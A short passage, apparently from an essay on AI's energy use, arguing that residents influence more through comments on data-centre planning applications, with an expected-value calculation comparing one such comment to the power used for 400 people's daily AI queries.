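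Individuals may have the most influence as citizens. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 400 million people asking twenty short questions a day. If a resident's comment on the planning application has a one-in-a-million chance of changing how the data centre gets its power, the comment's expected effect is the same as changing the power supply for 400 of those people's questions.
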